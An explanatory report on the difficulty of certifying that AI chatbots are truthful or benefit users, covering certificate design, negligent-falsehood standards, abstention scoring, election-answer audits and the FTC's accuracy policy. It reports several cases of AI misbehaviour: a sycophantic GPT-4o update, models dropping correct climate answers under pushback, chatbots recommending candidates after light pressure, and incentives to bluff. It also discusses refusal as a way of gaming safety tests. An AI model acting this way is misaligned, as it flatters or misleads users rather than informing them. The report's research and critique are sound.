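# Why it is hard to certify that an AI system is truthful or benefits its users

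## What a truth test or benefit certificate must establish

In certification, an independent body states that a product meets criteria set in advance. Aircraft, medicines and many electrical goods go through some form of certification before sale. As chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems came into everyday use, lawmakers, campaigners and researchers began to ask that companies likewise prove something about their AI systems before releasing them to the public. Most of these proposals concern danger, but some would also require proof that the system tells the truth or that its users end up better off.

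The demand stems from a dispute about who carries the burden of proof. Brookings recounts in *From bans to recalls* (2026) that for decades regulators treated information technology differently from drugs and medical devices, whose makers must prove safety before they can sell. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) objects that this reverses the burden in welfare, policing, education and employment, where people have to show that an AI system harmed them, while vendors rarely have to show that it works. Similarly, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that whoever releases an AI system should be responsible for proving that it performs as claimed.

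The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March 2026, would halt the building of large AI data centers until Congress passes laws under which the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are "safe and effective". That phrase comes from drug law, where "effective" has a fairly definite meaning because the maker names the condition that the drug treats. A general chatbot has no single purpose of this kind, and the bill leaves open what it would have to be effective at.

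The proposals of autumn 2026 were mostly narrower. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and many other groups wrote to the Senate to ask for mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models, citing catastrophic risks. Senate negotiators were by then debating whether AI companies should have to demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm, as Rozen reported for Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a new agency has review processes that ensure "safe and secure" AI. A developer could satisfy all of these without showing that any user had benefited. The public also doubts AI's everyday benefits. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in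 Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), a majority of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their everyday lives.

### Truth, benefit, safety and capability

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers health questions from the public. A parent might tell it that a two-year-old has a temperature of 39.5 °C and ask what to do. An examiner could test at least four things about this chatbot.

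A capability test measures whether the system can do a task, such as answering medical exam questions correctly. A safety test checks whether it avoids named harms, such as recommending an overdose or telling someone with chest pain to wait until morning. A truth test passes or fails the system on whether its outputs are true, accurate or honest. Benefit certification is a formal finding, made before release, that the system leaves its users better off than a stated alternative. In the parent's case, the alternative might be a search engine, a telephone nurse or a night of waiting.

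A pass on any one of these is weak evidence for the rest. A chatbot that declined every question would do well on most safety tests but help nobody. A chatbot that gave the parent a correct and complete list of the causes of fever, including meningitis, would do well on a truth test, but the list might send the family to hospital for an unnecessary night or hide the one line they needed. Capability doesn't guarantee truthful answers either, because a model can have the right information and not act on it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical experiment that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's answers dealt with the hazard.

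Companies and officials probably overlook the gap between capability and benefit more than any other, because capability scores are so easy to obtain. Developers publish many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. In a response to a request for comment on AI-enabled medical devices, the research institute Stanford HAI wrote that no existing benchmark is complex enough to certify a model as a therapist or to demonstrate a clinical treatment effect. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) extend the point beyond medicine by distinguishing outputs from outcomes. Outputs are measurements such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, which a tester can collect in a controlled setting. Outcomes are what happens to people and institutions once the system is in use. They argue that in high-stakes settings developers should have to show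 good outcomes as well as the absence of harm, and that the market has no agreed way to assess whether a system does more good than harm.

### How companies build a chatbot

What the health company would submit for certification depends on how it built the product. The core of the product is a language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the program and adjusts the weights until the program is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions are judged against what people wrote, which includes falsehoods. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gave the example of GPT-3, an early model, which would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

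In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on scores that human raters or automatic checks give to its own answers. The model learns to answer questions (a raw pretrained model may simply continue them with more questions) and to decline some requests. A rater's approval is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what matters, and training on it can produce a model that is better at pleasing people than informing them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a publicly released update to its GPT-4o model after it behaved sycophantically, telling users what they wanted to hear.

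The health company may not have done any of this training itself. Many firms rent a model from a developer and write a system prompt for it, which is a text of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally do not see ("give general information, do not diagnose, name the emergency number when symptoms are severe"). They also connect tools, such as a search engine, a database of medical guidelines or a memory of earlier chats, and the software adds the results to the model's input. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Each part of the system can also change independently. The developer may replace the model, or someone at the company may edit one line of the prompt.

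### The six parts of a certificate

Anyone issuing, reading or disputing a certificate for such a product needs to know what is being certified, what property is claimed, what threshold applies, what evidence supports the claim, who assessed it, and under what conditions the certificate lapses.

A certificate can cover a company, a model, an assembled product or one use of that product. Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this certificate attests to a documented, audited process for treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Konrad and colleagues want approval to apply to a specific use because AI's capability varies between tasks that look alike. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks,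 but consultants who used it on one complex managerial task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. A certificate for the model would have covered that task along with the others.

The property is what the certificate claims about the object. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which is abstract and needs an argument to connect it to any measurement. For the health chatbot, "states the dose printed on the package leaflet" is a criterion. "Truthful" and "helpful" are constructs, so a certificate that uses those words needs construct validity, which means its test has to measure the quality it claims to measure.

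A threshold turns a measurement into a pass or a fail, and a small change in the threshold can reverse the result. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) gives the example of a certificate with a score of 0.808 and a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.768 to 0.847. If the threshold is 0.75, the system may act because the whole interval is above it, but if the threshold is 0.80, it falls inside the interval and the decision must be referred to someone else. Nothing in the data favors 0.75 over 0.80. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying failure rates, treats the choice of threshold as a governance question that engineers cannot settle, and requires the threshold to be public and defensible to the people the system affects. A benefit certificate must also compare the system with whatever users would have done or used without it.

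Evidence has to fit the claim, the people and the setting. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a good fit. Researchers tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease with visible signs in the retina, by comparing its results on photographs with the judgment of ophthalmologists. That judgment served as the ground truth, the reference answer against which an examiner scores an output. The result supports the claim that the software detects the disease in such photographs. Claiming that it can guide referrals in a particular clinic would require further evidence.

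The assessor could be the company's own staff, a paid auditor, a licensed body or a government agency. Evans and colleagues imagine adjudication bodies, which would rule on single statements that someone has challenged, and separate certification bodies, which would judge whether a whole system is robustly truthful. A doctor with some time can judge one answer about a child's fever, but judging the system that produced it means forming a view of millions of answers it has yet to give.

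Lapse conditions matter more for software than for most certified goods, because software keeps changing after it is certified. The AMA, the American doctors' association, makes this point about mental-health chatbots and concludes that safety monitoring must continue after launch. A certificate can lapse after a set period or after an event. The certificate with the score of 0.808 calls for recalibration after ninety days. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, ties each piece of evidence to the exact configuration that produced it, including the model, prompts, tools, retrieval sources and memory. The response to a change then depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on the changed part. A trivial edit is recorded, a larger one requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, and a still larger one requires a new test. Konrad and colleagues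 add reports of problems in use as a trigger, with a named person who must act on them, and would withhold approval from any deployment without such a procedure, however well it scores.

### Specification and verification

Filling in the six parts involves two kinds of work, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Specification means stating exactly what the system must achieve, for whom, under what conditions and by what margin. Verification means gathering and checking evidence that the system does this.

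A standard can be precise and still be impossible to check. Suppose the health company promised that no user would suffer, within a year, any harm that calling a doctor would have prevented. If a user never called, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had. Evans and colleagues faced this difficulty when they considered a rule against damaging falsehoods. To enforce it, an assessor would have to trace a statement's consequences far beyond the conversation, and would miss people who were harmed indirectly or never noticed the deception. They chose a rule about the statements themselves, which is easier to check but does not address whether the statements cause harm.

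The opposite failure is a standard that anyone can check but that measures the wrong thing. One example is "Answers 90% of medical exam questions correctly", since exam questions are complete and well phrased, unlike most messages from worried parents. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same mistake in hiring. A model may accurately predict how long applicants would stay in a job, and an employer may read a low forecast as a lack of diligence, even though retention depends on working conditions and outside offers as well as character.

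They also show why more data may not help. Let O stand for everything in the records and Z for the hidden quality of interest. Any account of how the two relate has the form p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o), where p(o) is the pattern in the records and q(z | o) is an assumption about what lies behind them. Unless something restricts q, infinitely many choices of it fit the records equally well. For the health chatbot, O might be the chat logs and users' ratings, and Z whether each user was in fact better off. The satisfied users may have got good advice, or they may have got reassurance when some of them should have seen a doctor. Both accounts predict the same logs and ratings, so even a million more conversations would not separate them. Only another kind of evidence, such as a follow-up on the users' health, or an assumption defensible on medical grounds could do that.

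### A first draft for the health chatbot

Suppose the company certifies that its chatbot "gives accurate answers and helps people". Its evidence is the chatbot's good score on a set of medical questions and high ratings from trial users.

| Part | First draft | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Our health chatbot" | Is this the model alone, or the model with its prompt and tools? Does it include questions about children, or questions in Spanish? |
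| Property | "Gives accurate answers and helps people" | Accurate by which reference, when medical guidelines disagree? Is a true answer that omits a warning accurate? Does "helps" refer to health, peace of mind, or time and money? |
| Threshold | None | How many wrong answers in a thousand are too many, and does a wrong dose count the same as a wrong date? Helps more than what? Can gains to most users make up for serious harm to a few? |
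| Evidence | A test score and user ratings | Do the test questions resemble what people type? Can users tell good advice from bad? What happened to those who stopped replying? |
| Assessor | The company's staff | Who else has the access and the medical knowledge? Who would pay them, and who would choose the questions? |
| Lapse | None | Does the certificate survive a new model, an edited prompt or a revised guideline? How many reports of harm suspend it, and who decides? |

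The rows depend on one another. If the company names a telephone nurse as the comparator, it needs evidence about people who rang the nurse. If it certifies the model together with the prompt, any edit to the prompt could make the certificate lapse. Evidence for a narrower property, such as accuracy about the doses of common medicines, would be much easier to gather, but the certificate would no longer claim that the model helps people.

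Several schemes in force or under discussion overlap with such a certificate, though none requires exactly this one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement in 2026 under which a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that LegiScan lists as referred to House committees in July 2026, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers limit catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. In Germany, makers of health apps must show a positive effect on patients' care to win a permanent place on the list of apps that public insurers pay for. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets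 set requirements.

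## What counts as a truthful AI system

The health company promised in its draft certificate that its chatbot "gives accurate answers". Some people mean this by "truthful AI". Others mean that the system says only what is true, says what it internally represents as true, expresses confidence that matches how often it is right, or stays neutral where the public disagrees. A system can have one of these properties and lack another, so anyone testing for truthfulness has to specify which one they are testing.

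### Five properties

An AI system is truthful when its statements match the world. In the strictest version, as Evans and colleagues write it, every statement the system makes must be true. The health chatbot meets this condition when it tells the parent that antibiotics do not work against viruses.

An AI system is honest if it states only what it believes. Suppose a chatbot trained mostly on old family handbooks believes that aspirin is safe for a feverish toddler and tells a parent so. The chatbot is honest but not truthful, because doctors have warned against this use since the 1980s over a link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. It is debatable whether language models have beliefs. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict its behavior where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behavior.

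Accuracy on a question set is the share of its questions that the system gets right, say 460 out of 500. A good score does not guarantee that the system will be truthful in conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed these reversals. A parent who replies "but my mother always gave us aspirin" is pushing back in the same way.

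Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a calibrated chatbot gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. A chatbot that said "I am 60% sure" with every answer and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but four in ten of its answers would be wrong and the parent could not tell which. A chatbot that presented every answer as certain and was right 90% of the time would be much more accurate but worse calibrated.

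Neutrality means not taking sides on contested matters. If asked whether the state should make childhood vaccines compulsory, a neutral chatbot sets out the main arguments and favors none. If it treated the question of whether vaccines cause autism the same way, it would still sound neutral, but it would mislead parents about a question that the evidence has settled. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in a 2024 test of election answers, Anthropic's chatbot Claude described allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue" and did not mention that several official reviews had upheld the result.

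A neutrality test also needs someone to decide what is true. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, published a 100-question test of how often chatbots repeat falsehoods from the American left and right. Every chatbot except Grok repeated more from the left. One question asked what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". Every chatbot chose the correct answer, less than 1%. A question about hunger at any point in the year would have a higher true answer and could catch people who understate the problem. The balance of left and right falsehoods therefore depends heavily on which claims the test's author includes.

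### Why Evans and colleagues chose "negligent falsehoods"

*Truthful AI*, the first full proposal for holding AI systems to a standard of truth, argues that a standard of honesty would be too easy to evade. An assessor would have to identify the system's beliefs, and a developer could prevent this by making the system too opaque. A product with many parts might also state a falsehood without any part being dishonest, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be untrue. Training could make the problem worse, because a system rewarded both for honesty and for some profitable falsehood can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues still saw a use for honesty certificates, but only alongside a standard of truthfulness and for kinds of system whose beliefs an assessor can identify.

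They also decided against a broad standard that would require a system to be clear, informative, well calibrated and never misleading. They wanted AI to have all these qualities but thought the standard too vague to enforce. A ban on false statements is more definite, but assessors often do not know what is false, so they can at most forbid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. It would also be unfair to penalize a system for an error that no current AI could have caught. Their standard therefore prohibits negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such.

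To judge negligence, an assessor would consider what information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the subject, and how strict the field's standards of evidence are. The system's reasons for making the statement don't matter, so nobody has to prove that it intended to deceive. The aspirin answer would almost certainly count as negligent, because the warning is decades old and easy to find. If the chatbot said a brand of syrup was safe the day before the maker recalled it for contamination, the statement would be false but not negligent.

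The standard also rises as AI improves, because systems can avoid more errors and so more errors become negligent. Evans and colleagues intended this, and proposed starting with lenient rules and tightening them, with penalties that rise steeply for severe falsehoods. A rising standard complicates certification, since an unchanged chatbot could pass one year and fail the next merely because its competitors got better.

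Evans and colleagues imagine certification bodies that would assess a system before release, checking how often it states negligent falsehoods on average and how bad those falsehoods can get. Adjudication bodies would work after release, and a challenge to one statement could lead them to rule on the whole system. Blame would fall on the developer for building a system that does not reliably aim at truth, or on whoever instructed it badly. If the health company's system prompt told the chatbot to praise the company's own cough syrup, the company would be to blame.

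The evaluators might be a small panel of experts, a large open group like Wikipedia or a prediction market, or people working with AI systems. Evans and colleagues wanted developers to be able to present evidence, and wanted many rulings marked as provisional so that an early mistake would not bind later ones. They worried about political capture of these bodies. They also noted that evaluators need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. Otherwise they must either penalize claims that may be right or accept claims they cannot check. This was a remote concern with GPT-3, but current models answer specialist questions whose answers few people can check.

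### Hard cases

Fiction is the easiest of the difficult cases. If the parent asks for a bedtime story and the chatbot writes about a dragon that cures its fever by eating snow, the chatbot isn't asserting anything about fevers. A truth test therefore has to cover only what the system asserts, and an assessor has to read the context to identify those assertions. Mixed texts are harder to assess, such as a story in which a doctor names a real medicine and a wrong dose. A sensible rule would probably treat the dose as an assertion if a reader might act on it, but the verdict would then depend on the assessor's guess about what readers might do.

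Forecasts cannot be true or false when the system makes them. For a claim about the weather on a day next year, Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators make their own estimate from what is usual in that area and compare the claim with it. The same method works for a chatbot's claim that a child's fever "will probably pass within three days", since doctors know roughly how long such fevers last. If the child is still ill on the fourth day, that does not show that the forecast was negligent. Over a few thousand forecasts, an assessor could check whether the events the chatbot called probable happened about as often as the word suggests.

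Whether a system is negligent in repeating an outdated fact depends on what it could have looked up. The same sentence might be negligent from a chatbot with web search and excusable from one without, provided the second made clear how old its information was. But search can also introduce errors. On October 20, 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. As Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) recounts, the firm's numbers had appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races. They had also appeared in the averages of major poll aggregators, including The New York Times. Under the negligence standard, a system is not at fault if it had good reason to trust its source, so these answers were probably excusable on October 19 but were no longer excusable by the end of that week.

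The standard is weakest when true statements mislead by what they leave out. Its narrow form doesn't take into account how listeners react, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. "Paracetamol is safe for two-year-olds" is true at the right dose, but a parent who reads only that sentence may give too much. Evans and colleagues propose letting users ask follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. The parent could ask, "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" A misleading system would then have to admit the omission, refuse to answer, or state a falsehood that an assessor could catch. This seems a good remedy for a suspicious user with time to ask questions. It helps much less when users don't realize that anything is missing, which is usually the case when an omission has misled them.

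When nobody can settle a scientific question, Evans and colleagues propose judging a statement by how confidently it is made. Economists disagree, for example, about how minimum wages affect employment. A flat assertion that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would count as negligent, but a tentative version that mentioned the disagreement would pass. Even "It seems to me that the Earth is flat" would pass if the system added that almost every scientist disagrees. This is meant to leave room for challenges to a mistaken consensus. One objection is that developers would load every answer with caveats. Evans and colleagues reply that users would find this irritating and choose other products. They take more seriously the objection that a skilled persuader can mislead people with tentative language, and suggest that a system might have to state the consensus whenever it departs from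 it.

### Refusals and the price of a wrong answer

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot can trivially satisfy their definitions of truthfulness by staying silent, because it then never states a falsehood. They say that developers must also aim for usefulness. A test of truthfulness therefore needs some way to penalize refusals.

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) lists GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, among the tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who compete on such scores have a reason to build models that guess when they don't know the answer.

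Their remedy is to fix a required confidence t and state it in the instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by answering when it is more than t confident and abstaining otherwise.

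Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Model B answers 700, gets 651 right and 49 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 300. Model C answers none.

| Required confidence t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Silent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 651 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 600 | 602 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 200 | 504 | 0 |
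| 0.9 | 9 | −1,000 | 210 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −3,000 | −280 | 0 |

Each row scores the same answers with a different penalty for wrong ones. With no penalty, A wins easily. At t = 0.5, A and B nearly tie, because A has 149 more right answers than B and 151 more wrong ones. At t = 0.75, B wins by a wide margin, and at t = 0.95, the model that never answers beats both.

The health company's choice of row is a value judgment, as is any choice of threshold. Choosing t = 0.75 means that one wrong answer cancels three right ones. That may suit general questions about colds, but for doses a doctor might want 99 right answers for each wrong one, which means t = 0.99. The rule also oversimplifies the decision, because it penalizes every error equally and treats every "I don't know" as harmless, even one given to a parent whose child has a stiff neck and a rash, which can be signs of meningitis.

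The table holds the models' behavior fixed, but a model told t could adapt to it. Kalai and colleagues point out that one model could then be the best at every threshold, by answering more often when the penalty for errors is lower. If the test keeps t hidden, developers have to guess the trade-off. Models may not adapt well, however. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave explicit thresholds to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It abstained more as the threshold rose. But on questions where its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even though the rule favors answering all of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the same rule multiplied through by (1 − t), adds that the rule supplies an incentive but cannot ensure that a model accurately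 estimates its own chance of being right.

### Where the right answers come from

Every accuracy score depends on a list of reference answers and a method of comparing responses with them. TruthfulQA, a well-known test from 2021, asked questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Researchers have since tried several other sources of reference answers, and the choice of source affects what a score means.

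The simplest method is to ask for short facts and compare strings of text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts a response as correct only if, after normalization, it exactly matches an accepted form of the answer. This test is easy to run and repeat, but it rejects correct answers phrased in ways the testers didn't foresee, and few of the parent's questions can be answered in three words. For longer responses, testers often use another language model as the grader. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct.

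For recent events, the reference answers have to come from someone who reports on them. Stanford HAI audited six commercial chatbots against reporting from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse in Hindi, and nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of models against the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. When researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information. That is plausible, but the experiment also shows how much a high score can depend on agreeing with whoever wrote the reference answers.

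Another approach is to check a response against the sources it cites. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, a study for The New York Times in early 2026 found that 37% to 56% of answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited sources that did not support them. This check can fail a true answer, and it would have passed an answer that faithfully reported Wedgewood's polls.

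Other results from 2026 vary widely with the task. In the UNESCO-backed study, accuracy on policy analysis fell to 33.8%. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. In another test, experts judged more than 12,500 responses from four chatbots for the company Forum AI, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author was one of the experts. The faults they counted included a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets, so a single failure rate mixes neutrality and sourcing with truth and doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong.

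Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* proposes a test that outsiders can audit. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had found dozens of major errors when it asked chatbots about false claims in an earlier trial. For the new benchmark, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day. They score the responses on factuality, transparency (including communicating uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (including balance). These criteria cover most of the properties above but not honesty, which a tester who sees only the answers cannot observe.

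The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. People annotated the responses against Full Fact's own reference answers, and the charity published the questions, reference answers and analysis. Many responses were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But models presented old figures as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which is again a problem of omission. Asking the questions daily also revealed inconsistencies that asking them on only one day would have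 missed.

Full Fact published its reference answers, so anyone who thinks an answer is wrong or slanted can point to it and explain why. A certificate would benefit from the same openness. But developers can also read the answers, and if a model has already been exposed to them, repeating them is little evidence that it is truthful. Twenty-two questions are also too few to show how a chatbot handles everything else.

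### Seven chatbots on voting questions

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest of these recent tests, which concerned the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), commissioned Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so the prompts would resemble what voters type. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

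In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Scoring only stated facts would not have revealed this gap, which leaves Spanish speakers with less help.

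In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That share may be higher than the other study's 13.9% partly because it counts incomplete answers as failures, though the studies also differ in other ways.

The day before the election, NPR reported on the IFPG test and a small test of its own (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Posing as three New York voters with different politics, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). After two or three prompts, often just a remark that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and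 the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic estimated that requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Both are fair points about frequency, but they do not help a certifier whose specification is that the system never recommends candidates.

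The dispute over the main study was about what the researchers had tested. They asked Claude some of their questions through its API, which software developers use to send text directly to a model. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them comparable, though readers would need the paired answers to judge how similar they were. Anthropic also said that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Such changes do not necessarily affect people who use the API.

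The same argument arose in 2024, when testers put voters' questions to several models through developer interfaces and experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. In a version of their article in the Las Vegas Sun, the testers acknowledged that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public websites. Meta's Llama 2 had described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California, and Meta replied that Llama 2 was "a model for developers". But the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) pointed out that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were using it.

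A test of Claude's website is clearly the better evidence for someone who chats there. The health company rents its model through a developer interface (API), so the API results are closer to its case. But those tests didn't include the company's system prompt or its database of medical guidelines, so the company would still have to test the assembled chatbot.

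## Governments as judges of AI accuracy and neutrality

Charities, newsrooms and researchers ran the chatbot tests described so far, and a company that did badly risked little more than bad press. Since July 2025 the US government has tried to give accuracy and neutrality legal weight, first in its own purchases and then in the consumer market. It has relied on two executive orders and a proposed FTC policy statement, without any new act of Congress, and much of the legal dispute is about whether the government can do this without one.

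### From purchasing rules to consumer law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of objectionable ideas include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

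In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation, such as a summary of how they built and tested the model. Under the order, vendors can also meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, which an agency can read without ruling on thousands of answers. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), opposed the later FTC proposal in a joint comment to the FTC, but they accept that this order may be lawful because a government may generally choose what speech it pays for. They also point to the order's advice that the government be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

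Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order named Colorado's AI Act as a law that could force models to produce false results. The deadline passed in March. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), some observers assumed the administration had dropped the idea.

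On July 1, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC published a draft called *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it took comments until July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would create no new duties. The FTC would use it to explain to companies how it interprets an existing law and when it might sue them.

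### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision.

The FTC bases its argument on what users expect, saying that AI companies have promised, through their advertising and the nature of their products, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the FTC's evidence, including Anthropic's marketing of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure from a Forbes column about Anthropic research that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking. That figure shows how much harm a slanted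 answer could do, but it is weak evidence of what users believe about a company's aims.

The second premise is that hidden steering defeats this expectation. In the FTC's main example, a company secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives two more of the agency's examples: building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

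The FTC concludes from these that the company has probably deceived its customers, who may pay for a product that does not work as advertised. The company's motive is irrelevant, whether it is profit, public pressure, employees' politics or obedience to a state law. If the health company used its system prompt to instruct its chatbot to favor the company's own cough syrup, the theory would apply as it would to a political slant, and the case would be much easier to prove.

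The last premise is that a state cannot require a company to break federal law. Federal law therefore overrides a state law that requires deception.

The proposal is narrower than its title suggests. Hallucinations, which are false answers caused by a model's technical limits, do not violate Section 5 by themselves, although a company could still deceive people about how often they happen. The FTC does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. It accepts that a system has to balance accuracy against other aims, such as brevity and clarity, and that users may want something inaccurate, such as fiction.

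A company may steer its system toward an ideology, such as conservatism or socialism, if it says so clearly, so the FTC is not asking every chatbot to be neutral. But a line in the terms of service is not enough, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users would expect.

### Colorado's law as a test case

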